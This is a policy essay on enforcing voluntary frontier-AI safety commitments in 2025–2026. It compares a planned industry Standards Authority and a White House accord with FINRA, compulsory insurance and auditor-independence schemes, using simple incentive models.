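The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override them, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. If Congress did so without setting a comparable standard, publishing a framework would again be voluntary for developers that only the state laws cover. The Seoul pledge would regain some value, and opponents of a federal law could cite the pledge as a reason not to pass one.

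The federal government has gained influence over individual releases. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models until July. OpenAI later limited a release at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

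A threat of this kind could support a voluntary club, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports INPO, the nuclear operators' institute. But it has to fall more heavily on members that shirk. Let $G_s$ be what a shirker expects to lose from government action and $G_c$ what a compliant member expects to lose. With no further penalty from the club, complying beats shirking when

$$qsV + (G_s - G_c) \ge c.$$

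In the running example, with full compliance and one shirker in five caught, the difference between $G_s$ and $G_c$ must be at least 28. If the government is equally likely to block a careful company and a careless one, the difference is zero, and even a strong fear of the government gives companies no additional reason to keep their commitments.

The events of 2026 look closer to that case, since nothing public suggests that the government asked whether Anthropic or OpenAI had kept its Seoul promises. Federal pressure has so far replaced only part of what the clubs were meant to do, by giving someone outside the company the power to stop a release. Export controls can keep a model from customers, but they are poorly suited to making a company test a model during training or limit how its own staff use it. Officials may also block a model for foreign policy reasons that have little to do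 with how carefully its developer behaved.

The government could publish what it expects before a release and treat a company's record of following its safety framework as a reason for faster approval. Membership in good standing would then be valuable to a developer that wants to release quickly. But the government would need a reliable account of which members had kept their commitments, and neither the Forum nor the sponsors of the Seoul Commitments currently produce one.

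## Designs for a club with enforcement powers

A club that could discipline AI developers would need auditors that members cannot refuse and penalties they cannot escape by resigning. Two plans from September 2026 would provide part of this, and a proposal for compulsory insurance would provide more.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis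 Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release, with industry paying most of the cost. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Li Jia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. This is evidence against the view that they want a private body only to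 keep the government out, but the body they are planning has no public supervisor.

According to Li, the Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before deployment and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments.

The last of these jobs, interpretation, applies most directly to the Seoul Commitments, under which each signatory sets its own risk thresholds. A common interpretation could replace 20 separate ones. But the three founders would be interpreting promises that bind them, and all three have weakened or dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

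The working group has not decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubt that the Center has enough resources. The choice matters for enforcement because a body with its own test results would not have to rely on auditors hired by its members.

Membership is also undecided. The Standards Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Li reports that Meta and many developers of openly downloadable models will probably fall outside the first round, but may have to meet the standards later if their models become capable enough. It is hard to see how a private body could force an unwilling company to meet them.

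The possible leaders include former officials from both parties, such as Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, is a possible scientific adviser. METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, so Barnes would need to stay out of decisions about which evaluators to certify. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

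None of these accounts describes what would happen to a company that failed a test or hid an incident. Stan notes that the planners have not set out any enforcement powers. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the Standards Authority or published a charter for it.

### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The Securities Exchange Act requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to a registered association of brokers, and in practice FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses the legal right to do most kinds of brokerage business.

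FINRA can enforce smaller penalties because expulsion is so serious. It sends examiners to member firms, demands records and testimony, and can fine or suspend a firm that breaks the rules. A member of an ordinary club could resign rather than pay a fine, but a broker that refuses to pay risks losing its business. FINRA can also still bring a case against a firm for two years after it resigns.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises FINRA and approves most changes to its rules. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court, and the SEC may reduce or cancel the penalty.

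The SEC can also punish the private body itself. In 1996 it censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to act against its own members. Nasdaq dealers had been avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit on each trade high, and the association had not properly investigated. In the settlement, it agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. The association had full legal powers but was too lenient with the firms that ran it until a regulator stepped in.

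The 1938 law that created the system let brokers stay out of the association, but it also let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. Outsiders had to trade on the same terms as the general public, which made some lines of business very difficult. In 1983, Congress required nearly all brokers to join. Until then, the system was closer to a voluntary club with a valuable private benefit, but Congress had created that benefit by allowing members to treat outsiders worse, which antitrust law might otherwise have forbidden.

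### What is left without the law

Without a similar law, the Standards Authority would copy FINRA's rule-writing but not the reason that firms obey it.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided |
| Standards | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves most changes | The Standards Authority writes them, with no public approval |
| Monitoring | Its own examiners, who can demand records | Certified outside auditors, and possibly its own tests |
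| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | None announced |
| What a non-member loses | The right to do most brokerage business | Nothing announced |

The simple model of joining and shirking shows how much the law contributes. Let $W$ be the value of the business that the law reserves for members. If a shirker that the club catches loses this as well as the credential, complying beats shirking when

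$$q(sV + W) \ge c + R,$$

where $R$ is the value of any lead over rivals that a firm gives up by complying. Take the usual $V = 60$ and $c = 40$, with full compliance, and suppose that the reserved business is worth 2,000. For duties that cost no lead, the club needs to catch only 2% of shirkers. If complying also costs a lead worth 200, it needs to catch about 12%, and firms will still join because the alternative is to close. Without the law, $W$ is zero, and duties that cost a lead would again keep firms from joining.

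The calculation makes the FINRA model look better than it is in one respect. FINRA can expel one broker out of thousands without much disturbance to the market. A body with three leading AI developers could hardly put one of them out of business, and all three would know it. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a delay to a single model, would be the useful ones, and the threat of expulsion would serve mainly to enforce them.

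Members could supply part of the missing penalty by contract, with each depositing money that it would forfeit if an independent panel found a breach. In a club that catches one shirker in five, a deposit of 140 would be enough to enforce ordinary duties. But an honest member gains only 20 from belonging, so a 10% chance of losing both its deposit and the credential through a mistaken verdict would cancel that gain. Large penalties therefore require accurate judges. The contract would also bind only the firms that signed it.

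Customers could also make membership valuable. If banks or government departments bought AI services only from members in good standing, an expelled developer would lose those customers. Buyers would be more likely to adopt this rule if the Standards Authority published its verdicts. Antitrust law would limit how far members could promote the rule, because they would risk breaking the law by pressing customers to avoid a rival.

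A law that only required developers to join would not be enough either. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought the firm would probably win its argument that a private body cannot hold so much government power without supervision. A law giving the Standards Authority the power to close an AI company would therefore need to have a public agency supervise the Authority, which is the part of the original plan that stalled.

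### The White House's Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities) five days after news of the Standards Authority. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. All six companies had already signed the Seoul Commitments, so the accord reveals little about which companies are careful, but its terms go further on auditing.

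Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
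- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that the measures might eventually become law, but committed to them regardless.

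An auditor may check whether a company's controls work without checking whether they are strict enough. If a company accepts a high risk of helping someone build a weapon, its controls may work exactly as designed and still allow that risk. The accord, as reported, sets no common threshold for acceptable risk, which is also the main weakness of the Seoul Commitments.

"Independent audit" can also mean very different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer. A signatory could presumably satisfy the accord at the lowest level. The paper defines an audit as rigorous outside verification based on deep, secure access to private information, and finds that even the best current outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries.

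Audits increase the chance that someone will discover a breach. But under the reported terms, findings go to the board, and the company does not have to share them with the public, the White House or the other signatories. A shirker could therefore fail an audit without damaging its reputation.

Reporting to the board can still have legal consequences. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee a central safety risk. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed such a case against directors of an ice-cream maker after a fatal listeria outbreak. A written warning from an auditor would make it harder for an AI company's directors to claim ignorance. These lawsuits recover the company's losses, though, so they are a weak deterrent against harm that falls mostly on the public.

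The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could respond. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which could give the accord some force because it can act against companies that deceive customers about their conduct. The commission has brought dozens of cases against firms that falsely claimed to belong to privacy programs agreed between the United States and Europe. An AI company that falsely advertised its compliance with the accord might face a similar case if the commission chose to bring one.

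The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board could fix much of the accord's weakness if it received every auditor's report and could publish a company's failures, but an advisory board without those rights would add very little.

### Supporters and critics of the accord

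Supporters see the accord as faster progress than legislation could have delivered. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

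There is a good case for this view. Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed new rules, yet six competitors accepted outside audits in the same words. The wording is also specific enough for critics to check, for example, whether a company has appointed an auditor and formed a board committee.

Critics doubt that private promises can change what companies do under competitive pressure. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that reducing the risks takes legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between developers. Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, stresses the need to make AI labs' decisions serve the public interest in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. This need is a particular problem for the accord's fourth layer, because directors answer mainly to the company and its shareholders.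 Even an independent and diligent committee may therefore accept a risk that the public would not.

Some signatories also considered the accord insufficient. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". They may have had different next steps in mind, since Amodei has argued for slowing frontier development and Zuckerberg had opposed new federal oversight.

### Insurance as the enforcer

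Insurers could also enforce safety standards, because they pay for accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurance makes the world safer. Insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident and so less reason to prevent one. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's safety efforts outweigh this effect.

The paper lists the tools available to insurers. They can charge each customer according to its risk, require it to pay part of any loss, monitor its behaviour, and refuse cover unless it follows certain safety practices. After an accident, they can refuse to pay a customer that broke the terms of its policy. Insurers also sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

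Premiums can work where ordinary liability fails, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI accident would cause damage of 10,000, but the developer is worth only 1,000. Precautions cost 40 a year and lower the annual chance of an accident from 3% to 1%, which saves society 200 a year on average. The developer can lose no more than 1,000, so the precautions save it only 20 a year, and it does not take them.

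| Developer's position | What it saves by taking care | Does it pay the 40? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 20 | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects its own risk | 200, because the premium falls from 300 to 100 | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium for everyone | 0 | No |

The insurer doesn't need perfect information. If it detects carelessness with probability $q$ and then charges 300 instead of 100, taking care pays when $200q \ge 40$, so catching one careless developer in five is enough. At the same detection rate, the club in the running example, which could only withhold its name, needed a further penalty of 140. But an insurer that learns nothing about its customers is worse than no insurance, as the last row shows.

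Few developers would buy this insurance voluntarily, because a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one when most of the benefit goes to the victims. The paper therefore concludes that the government would have to require insurance. It recommends limiting the mandate to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude and leaving out routine failures, which customers and existing liability already give companies more reason to prevent.

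Compulsory insurance would resemble FINRA more than the Forum. Each developer would need a policy to operate, the insurer's conditions would serve as club standards, and its inspectors would check compliance. A developer that repeatedly broke the conditions would pay higher premiums and could eventually lose its cover, and therefore its right to operate. Refusing a claim after a catastrophe would be a poor sanction because it would leave the victims unpaid.

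The choice of insurer matters as much as the mandate. Sceptics of regulation by insurance point to cases in which insurers underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged box-checking that merely helped customers avoid liability. A careless developer would look for such an insurer. To prevent this, the paper favours a single specialised insurer for the leading developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, because the premiums would stay within the same business.

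A mutual insurer would give AI developers a shared stake in finding careless members, as the nuclear operators' insurer does alongside INPO. American law strengthens this incentive by requiring reactor operators to carry private liability insurance and to share any costs of a major accident above that coverage, whichever operator was responsible. Under a similar rule for AI, a major accident at one developer would cost the others money, in addition to any harm to the industry's reputation.

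It is much less certain that an insurer could estimate the premium. It would have only a handful of customers and no past AI catastrophes to learn from, and one widely shared flaw could cause accidents at several companies at once. The paper examines how insurers handled the closest precedents, which are cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Even a rough premium would help if it were clearly higher for careless firms. But the insurer would still have to judge which firms were careless, and like any outsider, it would have difficulty checking private decisions. A mandate could at least require developers to let the insurer's inspectors in.

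Insurance also has an upper limit, because no mutual could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people. Its premiums would reflect only the part of the damage it covered. For the worst risks, the safety conditions attached to a policy would probably do more good than the premium.

### Keeping a sponsor from weakening its own rules

Members of an industry club will sometimes want to relax a standard just when it becomes burdensome. Potoski and Prakash describe giving outsiders votes and requiring supermajorities as ways for a sponsor to limit its own power to relax standards.

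Suppose six companies and six outsiders sit on a council that sets an AI club's standards, and all the companies want to weaken one of the standards.

| Rule for weakening a standard | Votes needed | Outsiders the companies must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| Two-thirds majority | 8 of 12 | 2 |
| Three-quarters majority | 9 of 12 | 3 |
| Majority of each group | 4 of 6 in each | 4 |

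Counting the two groups' votes separately protects the standard better than requiring a large supermajority. The Forest Stewardship Council, the campaigners' program for certifying forests, similarly divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers with equal voting weight, so timber companies cannot win a vote simply by joining in large numbers.

Rules that make a standard hard to weaken can also make it hard to strengthen. This would be a serious drawback in AI, where a test may be out of date within a year. A council could allow a simple majority to tighten a standard but require a majority of each group to loosen it. The six outsiders would then need only one company's vote to pass a stricter rule.

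These protections fail if the companies choose the outsiders. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about standards for companies' climate policies, asks standards bodies to keep industry out of the selection of non-industry representatives, publish their sources of funding, and define each group of stakeholders precisely. Without precise definitions, a body could appear balanced by counting a consultant who works for AI developers as an "independent expert". The Forum would not meet these conditions, because its board consists entirely of member companies' representatives.

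A standard can also weaken without any vote if auditors become lenient. ISO 14001 divides the work to reduce this danger. The International Organization for Standardization writes the standard, separate firms certify factories, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The Standards Authority would both write the rules and approve the auditors. Since its members would presumably fund it, an auditor who was hard on a large member could risk losing both that member's contract and the Authority's licence.

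Separating the tasks may not be enough while companies choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In the experiment, some plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

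The Standards Authority could copy most of this by collecting fees from its members and assigning auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Repeating a test of a company's private decisions is also harder than measuring smoke again. Outside accreditation would be easier to arrange. Singapore has announced that a subsidiary of the government's media and technology agency will accredit private firms that probe customers' AI systems for weaknesses, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. A government-backed accreditor would not depend on AI developers for income, but it would need considerable expertise to judge evaluators of the most advanced models.

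None of these devices can stop a member from leaving. If outsiders impose a standard that a developer finds too expensive, the developer can resign and set its own, as long as membership is voluntary and nonmembers lose little. A council that anticipated this might avoid strict rules from the start. The voting rules would matter much more in a club like FINRA, whose members can't leave without giving up most of their business.

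### Standards that keep out smaller rivals

A club with power over its members could also acquire power over their competitors. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan for a standards body, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In remarks quoted by The Straits Times, Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them. Cohere has its own interest in the outcome, because it competes with these labs and would be subject to their rules.

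Compliance costs are a greater burden for small companies. A $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 5% for one with revenue of $100 million. The large company could therefore benefit from an expensive standard that does little for safety, if it drives away smaller competitors. Fees that rise with revenue would reduce this advantage, and a capability threshold would exempt companies whose models pose little danger.

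The content of a standard can favour incumbents even if compliance costs little. Suppose a rule requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can do this with their main models, which run on computers they control, but a developer that lets people download its model cannot recall the copies. The rule might be justified, since an irreversible release is riskier, but it would also eliminate a class of competitors. Li reports a worry that developers of open models will struggle to take part in writing such standards. If they join only once their models cross the threshold, the founders will already have settled the rules.

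A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that new bodies of this kind may not solve the underlying problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution to answer public concern about a risk.

American securities law protects competitors by forbidding FINRA rules that burden competition more than the law's purposes require, and the SEC considers this when it reviews the rules. The Standards Authority would have no such reviewer. A small developer that thought a standard was unfair could complain to the companies that wrote it or bring an antitrust lawsuit, which might take years. Public supervision would let the Standards Authority punish its members and give their rivals somewhere to appeal.
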